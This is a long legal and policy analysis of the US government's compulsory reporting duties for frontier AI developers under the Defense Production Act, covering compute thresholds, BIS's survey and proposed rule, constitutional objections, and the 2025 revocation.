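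The question about weights concerned theft. Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards.

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any such tests they had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

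Biden's order required companies to report the results of these tests but not to run them. A developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon could truthfully report that it had no results. That limit fits section 705, which lets the government find out what a firm knows but probably doesn't let it make the firm run an experiment.

The second duty covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cloud provider with such a cluster would have to report it even if the provider had never trained a model.

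### What the thresholds meant in chips

A company can't be sure that an unfinished model will be dangerous, so the order also needed a test that a company could apply in advance. It told Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. In the meantime, the reporting duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
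- any cluster in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

An operation here is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly used for training. In practice a chip reaches only part of that speed because it waits for data and for other chips. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100s would perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 146 days.

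That comes to about 2.9 million chip-days. The developer in the earlier example of the priority power wanted only 240,000. If its chips were H100s, its training run would have taken about 8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twelfth of the threshold, so the developer would have had nothing to report.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A hundred H100s would reach it in about 29 days, and 20,000 in three and a half hours. A well-funded university laboratory could plausibly have crossed it.

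It wasn't entirely clear, though, that such a laboratory had to report. Section 4.2 imposed its first duty on developers of potential dual-use foundation models, which the order defined partly by their broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. A model trained mainly on DNA might have neither, so the laboratory could have argued that its model fell outside the definition. Commerce could have replied that the order required compliance for "any model" above the threshold, and that the separate threshold for biology would otherwise have little effect.

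The cluster threshold was more ambiguous. Some AI chips can skip part of their arithmetic when enough numbers are zero, a feature called sparsity, and the H100's data sheet lists its speed with that feature on. Developers seldom benefit from it in training. At the listed speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second, a cluster reaches 10^20 with about 50,500 chips. Without sparsity, it needs about 101,000. An owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have concluded either that it had to report or that it didn't.

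The model threshold measured the operations a developer actually used, while the cluster threshold measured what the hardware could do at full speed. A cluster of 101,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilization could train a model past 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 would need five months, so some reportable models would come from clusters that nobody had to report.

### The survey of January 2024

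The order gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose the duties. BIS used a tool it already had, the compulsory industrial base survey, and sent it out on January 26.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had described the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The answers would give the government information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The White House also said publicly that month that Commerce had begun to require reports. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded that this apparently referred to the survey.

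BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It has said the survey collected the information that section 4.2 called for, so the questions presumably followed the order's list: training, model weights, security, red-team tests and computing clusters. When BIS proposed a permanent rule that September, it did not say how many companies it had surveyed, but it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at that point, which suggests that it surveyed a small group.

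The government has revealed very little about what companies reported. In October, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that companies had reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. It did not name the companies or give any of the results.

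That announcement shows that at least some companies complied, but it's unclear which models they tested. BIS noted in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The companies might have reported tests on one of the rare models above the threshold, on a model they had not yet released, or on smaller models that they didn't strictly have to cover.

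The test results may also have been hard to compare. Three days after the survey went out, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but didn't yet have to meet a common standard. One company might ask trained biologists to spend weeks probing a model while another gave its model a multiple-choice exam, and both could report finding no serious biological risk.

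In a 2025 filing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among its recent surveys. BIS normally finishes a report within 12 to 18 months of a request and publishes only combined figures, to protect individual firms. With so few respondents, even combined figures could expose a company's plans. If three companies expected to cross the threshold, for example, any two that shared their answers could work out the third's from the total.

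### The proposed rule of September 2024

An industrial base survey usually asks for three years of past data and a one-year forecast. It describes an industry at one point in time, and in AI that description could soon be out of date. BIS therefore proposed to turn the survey, which it now called a pilot, into an ongoing reporting requirement.

The draft, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have added a section to the rules for industrial base surveys. Public comments were due by October 11. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. BIS had not yet made the rule final.

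BIS said it wanted the information to find out whether enough American companies were building these models to supply the defense industry, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them, and what enemies might do with them. On the first question, Wilson Sonsini's law firm memo *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* pointed out that BIS might use the reports to decide whether to fund developers of particular kinds of model.

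#### Changes to the thresholds

BIS kept the main figure for models but changed the test for clusters in three ways.

| | Executive order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
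| Cluster's network speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data center | No condition |

The words "without sparsity" settled the earlier ambiguity in favor of the higher chip count, about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the owner of 70,000 would not have had to report. But BIS didn't specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers were starting to use for training. At 8-bit speeds, the same 70,000 chips would have exceeded the threshold.

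Dropping the single-site condition had the opposite effect, because it brought in clusters spread over several buildings. Under the order, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two linked data centers could have treated them as two clusters, each below the reporting threshold if performance was measured without sparsity. Under the draft, they would have counted as one cluster of 120,000 if the links were fast enough. The draft's higher minimum network speed excluded some clusters with slower networks, which are less suited to training one large model.

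BIS also explained that one multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. This step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, makes up most of the work in training, so a developer that counted it as one operation could train a model with almost twice the computing power before it had to report.

The draft defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after the main run. The draft didn't explain whether to add successive runs together. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 5 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be over the threshold under the order, which counted all the computing power used to train a model. Under the draft, the developer could argue that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

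#### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

A company would have had to email BIS on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 if it was carrying out a training run or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to do so in the next six months.

After receiving a company's notice, BIS would send questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found a response incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS wanted clarification, the company would have seven days but could ask for more time. BIS could also ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability, and about any activity or risk that raised national security concerns.

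A developer planning to start a large run on September 1 would have to include it in its April 15 notice. If BIS sent questions a week later, the answers would be due on May 22, and officials would have more than three months to study the developer's security before training began.

The system would have worked less well for training runs planned at short notice. A developer with 101,000 H100s that decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1 could have finished it by May 30, before its next notice was due on July 15. The draft also didn't require companies to wait for BIS to reply to a notice or approve a run.

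A company with nothing new to report after a notice would have had to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters, and could then have stopped. Companies that had answered the January survey would have had to report only changes.

#### Who would have had to report

The duty applied to American citizens and permanent residents, people in the United States, and organizations set up under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS specified that "company" could include universities and research centers, even nonprofit ones.

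That left a gap for foreign companies. A developer incorporated abroad could rent chips in Texas and train a model there without being covered itself, though any American subsidiary or staff involved might be. The American owner of the chips would have to report a large enough cluster, but not necessarily what the customer was training. Biden's order addressed foreign customers separately, telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring reports from cloud providers under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

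BIS estimated that the new reports would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about two months of full-time work for one employee. An ordinary BIS survey takes a company 11 hours on average.

The cost of reporting was small. In its 2025 filing, BIS valued an hour of a respondent's time at $57.78. At that rate, the 5,000 hours would cost about $289,000 a year, or less than $20,000 for each of 15 companies. AI engineers and lawyers cost far more per hour, but even at ten times the rate, each company would spend less than $200,000 a year, which is minor for a firm that can rent 20,000 AI chips for five months.

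### Whether computing power was the right test

BIS invited comments on its thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts and held a public consultation between August and October 2024. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), they wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would suit advanced AI or how governments should set them.

The main objection to counting operations is that the count is a poor proxy for risk. A large weather-forecasting model might use more than 10^26 operations and endanger nobody, while a small model trained on data about dangerous pathogens might do more harm than a large chatbot. Biden's order partly addressed the risk from small models by setting a lower threshold for those trained on biological data. BIS left that threshold out of its draft rule, so developers of small biological models, which the 10^26 threshold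 suited least, would not have had to file quarterly reports on them until BIS carried out the separate survey.

A fixed count also becomes a weaker test as training methods improve. If researchers halve the number of operations needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in one year takes 4 × 10^25 two years later, and its developer no longer has to report. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, which may give the small model some of the larger one's abilities with far fewer operations of its own.

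Developers can also make a model more capable after training by connecting it to software tools or letting it spend more time on each question. Neither step requires the model to learn from data, so neither would count toward the threshold.

The strongest reply is that a developer can estimate a run's operations before it starts, from the number of chips and days it has booked, but can't measure the model's abilities until there is a model to test. BIS wanted six months' notice, which a reporting rule based on abilities couldn't have provided.

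A reporting threshold based on a model's abilities would also have required someone to test for them. If the information power doesn't let the government demand an experiment, a developer could have avoided reporting by not testing for dangerous abilities. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training gives developers no such reason to avoid testing.

The draft didn't forbid any training, so the developer of a harmless weather model above the threshold would only have had to file some paperwork. A threshold that decided whether a company could train a model would need to be much more accurate. The count was a reasonable way to choose whom to question, provided that BIS kept lowering the threshold as methods improved. BIS was required to update its technical conditions, but it suggested that updates might limit the number of companies that had to report, which points toward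 raising the threshold.

### Burden, secrecy and missing information

Senator Ted Cruz attacked the reporting duties before BIS published its draft. In a July 2024 letter to Raimondo (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he called them burdensome and invasive and argued that Biden's order would protect powerful AI companies from new competitors.

BIS's estimates don't support that argument as far as reporting is concerned. BIS expected only "well-resourced" technology companies to cross the thresholds, so a start-up with a few hundred chips would have had nothing to report. Cruz's concern would have become more serious if chips had become cheaper and BIS had kept the same thresholds, because smaller firms would then have begun to cross them.

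Cruz also objected that officials who might see companies' secrets had close ties to the dominant firms. He cited Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at NIST's AI Safety Institute, who had led a team at OpenAI. The draft promised to keep reports confidential under section 705, but that section has no rule about which officials may read a report or where they worked before. A company worried about a rival's former employee would have had to rely on other laws and Commerce's good judgment.

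BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single file describing how each leading company guarded its weights would have been very useful to a foreign spy. Asking for less detail would have reduced that risk, but it would also have made it harder for the government to judge whether a company's security was good enough.

Other commenters wanted BIS to collect more. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked for the raw data from red-team tests and anonymized profiles of the testers. Officials could have used these to tell whether a test involved weeks of work by trained biologists or only a multiple-choice exam. But raw data could also contain working instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack, which would make storage even harder.

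The institute also proposed a registry of large clusters of advanced chips in the United States. A registry with a lower threshold than the draft's would have shown officials the cluster of 20,000 H100s that could train a reportable model in five months.

The Future of Life Institute and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) both suggested that BIS should hear from sources other than the companies. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report. The Future of Life Institute wanted a confidential channel for workers at the companies, partly to catch findings that a company had missed or hidden.

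These proposals addressed a weakness in the draft, which depended on companies to notify BIS of their own plans and describe their own tests. Section 705 would have let officials inspect premises or question staff under oath, but they would first have needed a reason, such as an employee's tip, to suspect that a report was wrong.

### What the reports would have revealed about research

Under the rule, the government would have learned about some models unknown to the public. The duty to report began when a company planned to train a model, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model doesn't require a release. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only inside its own laboratory would still have had to report it.

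Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, told Boak that officials wanted to know that systems were safe before release, but the government would not necessarily have seen safety results by then. Suppose a developer finished training a model on April 20, tested it in May and released it on June 1. It might have answered BIS's questions about its April notice before it had any results. Unless BIS asked again, the results might not arrive until the developer answered questions about its July notice, for which it would have another 30 days.

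Much of a laboratory's research would have stayed below the threshold because researchers usually test new methods on small models before using them in a large one. A company could run 1,000 experiments of 10^23 operations each, 10^26 in total, without having to report any of them. Those experiments might produce a method that made the next large model much cheaper to train, and BIS could learn of the method only indirectly, if at all.

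The requirement to report training runs also generally didn't cover research done by AI systems. A model that writes code, proposes an experiment or analyzes results is usually not learning from data, so it isn't being trained. A laboratory could have used 20,000 H100s for a year to run AI systems doing research without notifying BIS. It would have had to report a cluster of 101,000 chips, but the cluster's size wouldn't have shown whether the laboratory was training a model or running thousands of copies of an existing one.

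BIS could have learned more by asking companies follow-up questions. The order covered activities related to "developing" a dual-use foundation model as well as training one, which arguably included small experiments toward a larger model. Once a company had sent a notice, officials could have asked how many experiments it was running, how much of its research AI systems were doing, and whether those systems were speeding up the research. None of these questions was on the draft's list of required topics, so BIS would have had to know enough about the company's work to think of them. A company whose training runs and clusters all stayed below the thresholds would not have received the questions unless BIS sent it a separate survey.

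## Whether the Act allowed compulsory AI reporting

No court ever ruled on section 4.2 of Biden's order. The only known lawsuit about it sought public records and didn't ask the judge to decide whether the reporting duties were lawful. In November 2023 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked the Commerce Department for records showing what law let it demand reports from AI developers. The department missed its December 28 deadline, and the foundation sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on January 10, 2024.

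Probably only a company that had to report could have brought a direct challenge, and none seemed eager to. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reviews the companies' comments on the draft rule. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security. Neither objected to compulsory reporting as such, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Trump rescinded the order three months later.

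A president can't bind private companies by executive order alone. The power has to come from the Constitution or from Congress, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* (2023) explains. Within days of Biden's order another firm, Covington, picked out section 705 of the Act as the likeliest source. The government's case has five steps:

1. Section 705 lets the president study industries.
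2. AI developers belong to the industrial base he may study, even if they have no defense contract.
3. Safety-test results and security measures help show what that base can do for national defense.
4. The government may collect this information every quarter, not only in occasional surveys.
5. Congress didn't have to authorize this more clearly.

### Studying an industry that has no shortage

Section 705 has expressly covered studies of the industrial base since 2003, and critics didn't deny this. They argued that the information power exists only to help run the rest of the Act, and that the rest of the Act is about production.

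Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, testified at a March 2024 hearing, printed as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). He said the supply of AI was under no threat, since the United States led the world in AI, and that reporting would not increase the supply.

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) accepted that section 705 is broad but stressed that it covers only information for enforcing or administering the Act. She took the Act's purpose to be securing goods and services critical to defense, and said presidents had mostly used it for tangible needs such as fuel and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and she thought the reports looked more like preparation for future regulation than support for production.

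The best reply is that the government could never use a survey to discover a shortage if it had to prove one before asking questions. Congress also could have required a finding of scarcity in section 705, as it did in section 101(b) for control of the civilian market, but it did not.

Section 705 also doesn't require an emergency, though some critics objected that there wasn't one. Mehra herself quotes a passage of the Act about meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the country was not at war, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) made a similar point in its comment on the draft rule.

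President George H. W. Bush had shared some of this unease. In 1992, after signing a renewal of the Act, he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and later practice did not follow it. BIS assessed the AI industry in 1994, as Bullock notes, and Congress added industry studies to the section in 2003.

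### Companies that had never sold to the military

The Act's definition of the industrial base includes firms that the government could reasonably expect to supply national defense. BIS therefore had to show that developers of dual-use foundation models were such firms.

In its draft rule in the Federal Register, BIS noted that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to improve accuracy and maneuverability. Makers of satellites and radar used them to filter out noise, and security companies used them to detect cyberattacks faster. BIS argued that foundation models could further improve these products, and that without them American defense suppliers would fall behind foreign ones.

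This argument has a gap, because BIS's examples mostly involved AI built for one job, and it wrote about what foundation models *could* add. However, the definition requires only a reasonable expectation. Later events also made the point easier to prove than it would have been before a judge in 2024. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Act on Anthropic, which, according to the court in the *Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order* (2026), would mean the company was essential to national security.

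Critics also worried more generally that the definition had no clear limit. The National Taxpayers Union warned in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that a president could describe almost any industry as tangentially related to defense. Chilson likewise told Mace that Biden's order contained no limiting principle.

They were largely right that the government may question a wide range of firms, but Congress chose that breadth. The government is more limited in what it may ask. For example, the army buys bread, so BIS could plausibly survey a bakery about its ovens and flour suppliers, but it would struggle to explain why it needed the bakery's secret recipe.

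### What safety tests have to do with supply

Safety tests are harder to connect to the industrial base, but BIS had good reason to ask whether models were reliable and secure enough for military use. A missile maker's failure rate matters as much as its output, and the same goes for software. Commerce had already asked telecommunications companies about security incidents in 2011.

BIS had a weaker reason to ask what enemies might do with the models. A test showing that a model can help a novice grow a pathogen reveals a danger the industry creates, rather than a capability it can offer the military. BIS answered that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. That's plausible, because national defense includes homeland security and the industrial base would have to supply the countermeasures. But this argument links the tests to the industrial base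 only indirectly, and the government might have had to rely on its general power to collect information for administering the Act.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order did not require tests or permission to train a model, but critics often attacked it as if it did. In a letter to Raimondo, 20 states objected to a "gatekeeping function" based on mandatory testing and reporting, according to the Utah Attorney General. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute told the House hearing that developers would have to submit to government-run red-team tests.

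Another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, said the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would curtail innovation. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo by the legal research institute LawAI, called this kind of objection legally dubious. The objection is also weak because, under the rule, a developer could start a training run regardless of what BIS thought of its answers.

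Critics had a better argument about motive. Section 4.2 was titled "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", and BIS published its full account of the defense industry's needs more than ten months after the order. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped the same department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason didn't match the evidence. A developer could have argued that BIS was similarly using defense supply as a pretext for safety regulation.

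The government could have replied that the two aims overlap, since the military also wants safe and reliable models. Biden had also invoked the Act from the start. Much of the language that Mehra criticizes, about discrimination and workers' jobs, comes from the order's general statements of policy, while Section 4.2 covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

Mehra herself thought courts would probably defer to an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Section 4.2 was close to such an order. The disagreement is over how closely a president must tie the questions to a particular threat. Mehra would require a concrete "nexus" with defense capabilities, a specific threat and a tangible defense need.

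She takes the idea of a nexus from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down an order that President Bill Clinton had issued under a procurement law. The court ruled that the order conflicted with federal labor law, so the case gives her test only modest support. Section 705 requires a link to the Act but doesn't mention a specific threat.

### A standing duty instead of a survey

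LawAI called indefinite reporting unusual for an industrial base survey, and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to it too.

Bullock gives the strongest textual defense of compulsory reporting. The Act does not require a survey to end, and Congress let the president collect information "by regulation", which is how governments normally impose continuing duties. He quotes Baker, who wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also expected its use on AI companies to cause controversy.

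History also supports the government's position. During the Korean War, the price office made sellers keep continuing records, and the courts enforced its demands to see them. In section 705, Congress wrote that the power *includes* studies, so it is not limited to them. This weakens the objection that the price office was enforcing price ceilings, whereas a "study" normally ends with a report.

The two preconditions on the information power could have caused more trouble. One requires an official to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. Under the draft, BIS's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so a company could have argued that BIS was leaving the scope open. BIS could probably have met this objection by writing a new statement for each set of questions, since the Ninth Circuit accepted a very broad statement of scope in *Westside Ford*.

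BIS also had to check that no agency already held adequate data. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, test their models. A company could have objected that BIS was asking for results the institute already had.

The January 2024 survey avoided most of these problems because it went to selected companies, took a familiar form, and was part of a program BIS had run for decades. A court could have rejected the quarterly rule and still upheld the survey.

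### Whether Congress had to speak more clearly

Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive branch decide a matter of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a little-used provision to shift electricity generation away from coal. The justices asked whether the history, breadth and significance of the claimed power gave them reason to hesitate before concluding that Congress had granted it.

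Mehra argued that AI reporting might qualify. She wrote that compliance could delay products and that legislators in 45 states had introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. Chilson added that Congress was considering 28 bills of its own, and that the Act did not let the president act before Congress did.

The cost of the reports is a weak argument for applying the major questions doctrine. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. At the hourly rate BIS used, the AI reports would have cost about $289,000 a year, less than a millionth of that sum. The doctrine concerns the power the government claims, and a power to ask questions about AI is much smaller than a power to forbid training it, even if, as critics could reply, AI itself is enormously important.

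The pending bills also do little to settle what section 705 already allowed, because Congress doesn't withdraw an existing power by considering a new law. Congressional inaction doesn't create a power either, although Representative Gerald Connolly told the hearing that the president had an obligation to act because Congress had not.

Mace raised the critics' best point by asking whether the government, if it could demand safety tests from AI developers, could also demand sensitive plans from firms in any emerging field. A court might well have hesitated if government lawyers had answered yes without qualification. A better argument would have been that every question put to firms must bear on national defense and that Congress had clearly authorized industry studies.

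It was also uncertain how far the doctrine applied to presidents and national security. Mehra thought courts might extend it to executive orders but would defer more on foreign threats. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a different emergency law did not let President Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency powers. That makes it riskier for a future president to rely on the word "defense" alone.

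### What *Loper Bright* changed

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law it administered. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than three months before BIS published its draft. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves.

BIS could therefore not have won simply by showing that its reading of section 705 was reasonable. A judge would have decided whether a pathogen test is evidence of an industry's "capabilities". Losing *Chevron* deference may have made little difference, though, because courts had often been reluctant to apply it to laws that several agencies administer, and six departments share the Act's main powers.

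The justices also recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, for example by using a word such as "appropriate". In those cases, a court sets the outer limits of that discretion and checks that the agency acted reasonably within them. Section 705 covers information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", so if a judge decided that safety tests could bear on national defense, the government would have had wide latitude over which tests to ask about.

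The National Defense University's press (NDU Press 2025) published a hypothetical scenario in which large defense contractors used these recent rulings to delay a wartime mobilization through litigation. Such contractors would have far more at stake than a company filling in a questionnaire. Together, the two doctrines would have made the AI case less predictable, but the government would probably still have won on the survey. The outcome for the quarterly rule was less certain, mainly because of its open-ended questions.

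### The Fourth Amendment

A company could also have argued that the reporting requirement was an unreasonable search. The usual standard comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. Under that standard, the agency must have authority for the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

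Most of BIS's topics would have passed. The most likely exception was its request for other information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which gives a company little idea of what to hand over. BIS could have fixed this by asking specific follow-up questions.

Courts have disagreed about whether governments can require companies to report regularly. In 1974 the Supreme Court let the Treasury make banks report large cash transactions. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data on all their local hosts every month. The AI rule looks more like the bank rule, because it covered a few companies and mostly concerned their own work.

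A company must also generally have a chance to contest a demand before it faces punishment for refusing. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law on hotel records in 2015 because it gave hotels no such chance. A subpoena under section 705 meets this requirement because the government must ask a court to enforce it. BIS's draft set deadlines without describing any review, so a company might have had to sue to contest a demand before being punished.

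### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, but courts usually accept demands for plain facts, such as those on a tax return.

Whether a reporting requirement demands facts or opinions can affect whether it is constitutional. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers San Francisco, considered a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessments to the state on request. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content, even though the state promised to keep the assessments confidential.

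An AI developer could have cited that ruling if BIS had asked it to judge how dangerous its model was. The ruling would have been less help against a request for a test score. The government could also have pointed out that it was asking about weapons and cyberattacks, not about lawful speech that children might see.

Thierer also warned at the hearing that officials might use test data to pressure companies over their models' output. The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. A developer could use that ruling against officials who abused a report, but the possibility of abuse would probably not excuse the developer from filing one.

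### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this can include trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to register its pesticides. The outcome depended largely on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

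- From 1972 to 1978 the law protected data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing that data, or using it to evaluate a competitor's application, could be a taking.
- After 1978 the law told companies that the agency might use or disclose some of their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

Requiring a firm to give BIS a secret would probably not be a taking, because the secret would keep its value as long as BIS protected it. If BIS published the secret, that might be a taking. Section 705 provides for confidentiality, as the 1972 law did, but it also allows the president to release information in the interest of national defense.

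The government could not have relied heavily on that warning. Monsanto received a license to sell pesticides, but an AI developer would have received nothing in return for its report. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand property.

Even a successful claim would normally bring compensation, not an order blocking the report. Compensation would also be hard to win if spies stole the secret, since the government would not have chosen to release it. Mace noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account in 2023. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked BIS to store the reports securely and exempt them from public-records requests.

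### Three demands compared

The strength of all these objections depends on what the government asks for.

| | Number of AI chips | Result of a dangerous-capability test | Unpublished research method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the industrial base | Direct | Direct for reliability, indirect for misuse | Indirect |
| Fourth Amendment | Specific and relevant | Specific if BIS names the test | Hard to define |
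| Compelled speech | Plain fact | Fact, unless BIS asks for an opinion | Requires an explanation |
| Value as a trade secret | Usually limited | Varies | Often very high |

A demand for the number of chips is the easiest to defend. The number measures what a company can produce, much as the number of machine tools does for a factory, and the company can answer with a single figure. A demand for the chips' locations is more sensitive. Mace cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who warned that foreign attackers could use a list of computing clusters to choose targets.

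A demand for test results is defensible if BIS asks what the company tested, how it ran the test and what score the model got. The demand is harder to defend if the company must also say whether the model is too dangerous to release, or if BIS can't explain how the results affect national defense.

A requirement to describe unpublished research is the hardest to justify. BIS surveys already cover research and development, but a full account of a new training method could reveal a company's main advantage. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects model algorithms, though not weights. Their argument mainly concerns restrictions on research and publication, and a confidential report wouldn't stop a company from publishing. BIS could avoid much of the difficulty by asking how much computing power a new method saves rather than how it works.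 The answer would help BIS estimate what the industry can build.

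## The 2025 revocation and what replaced compulsory reporting

President Donald Trump ended the duty to report AI training runs on January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office. In *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), he revoked 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, including the AI order (item 59). Since then, federal officials have mostly relied on companies to show them unreleased models voluntarily, while California and New York have passed disclosure laws.

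### The reasons for the revocation

In the introduction to his January 20 order, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but didn't mention AI. The White House explained the AI decision three days later in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025). It argued that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten the country's lead in technology. In a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

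The complaint about burden is weak when applied to the reports, which BIS estimated would cost each company less than $20,000 a year. But the White House was attacking Biden's whole order, which also covered discrimination, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under Biden, replied that Biden's policies protected both innovation and the public. She called Trump's approach "backward looking" because agencies would now spend their time reviewing programs that already helped people (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). O'Brien and Parvini also noted that agencies had already finished much of the work Biden ordered. The reporting duty was one major part still in operation, so the revocation affected it more than most other parts of the order.

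Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another former Biden official, expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures and perhaps resist working with government safety institutes. He told the privacy association IAPP that the country was now in "a live experiment" on whether companies would govern AI voluntarily (*Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). His prediction about safety institutes has not held up well in the United States, where five leading companies had agreed to government testing by May 2026.

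### What Trump revoked and what he left in place

In 2025, Trump revoked Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to use the information power on AI developers. The power itself comes from section 705 of the Act, which only Congress can repeal.

Trump also left intact the rules that let Commerce use the information power. Obama's 2012 order, which delegated that power, was not on the list of 78. Trump's order did not affect the BIS rules for compulsory industrial base surveys either, and it included the usual clause that it does not impair authority the law grants to a department. BIS has continued to send surveys, including the one on 3D printing in November 2026.

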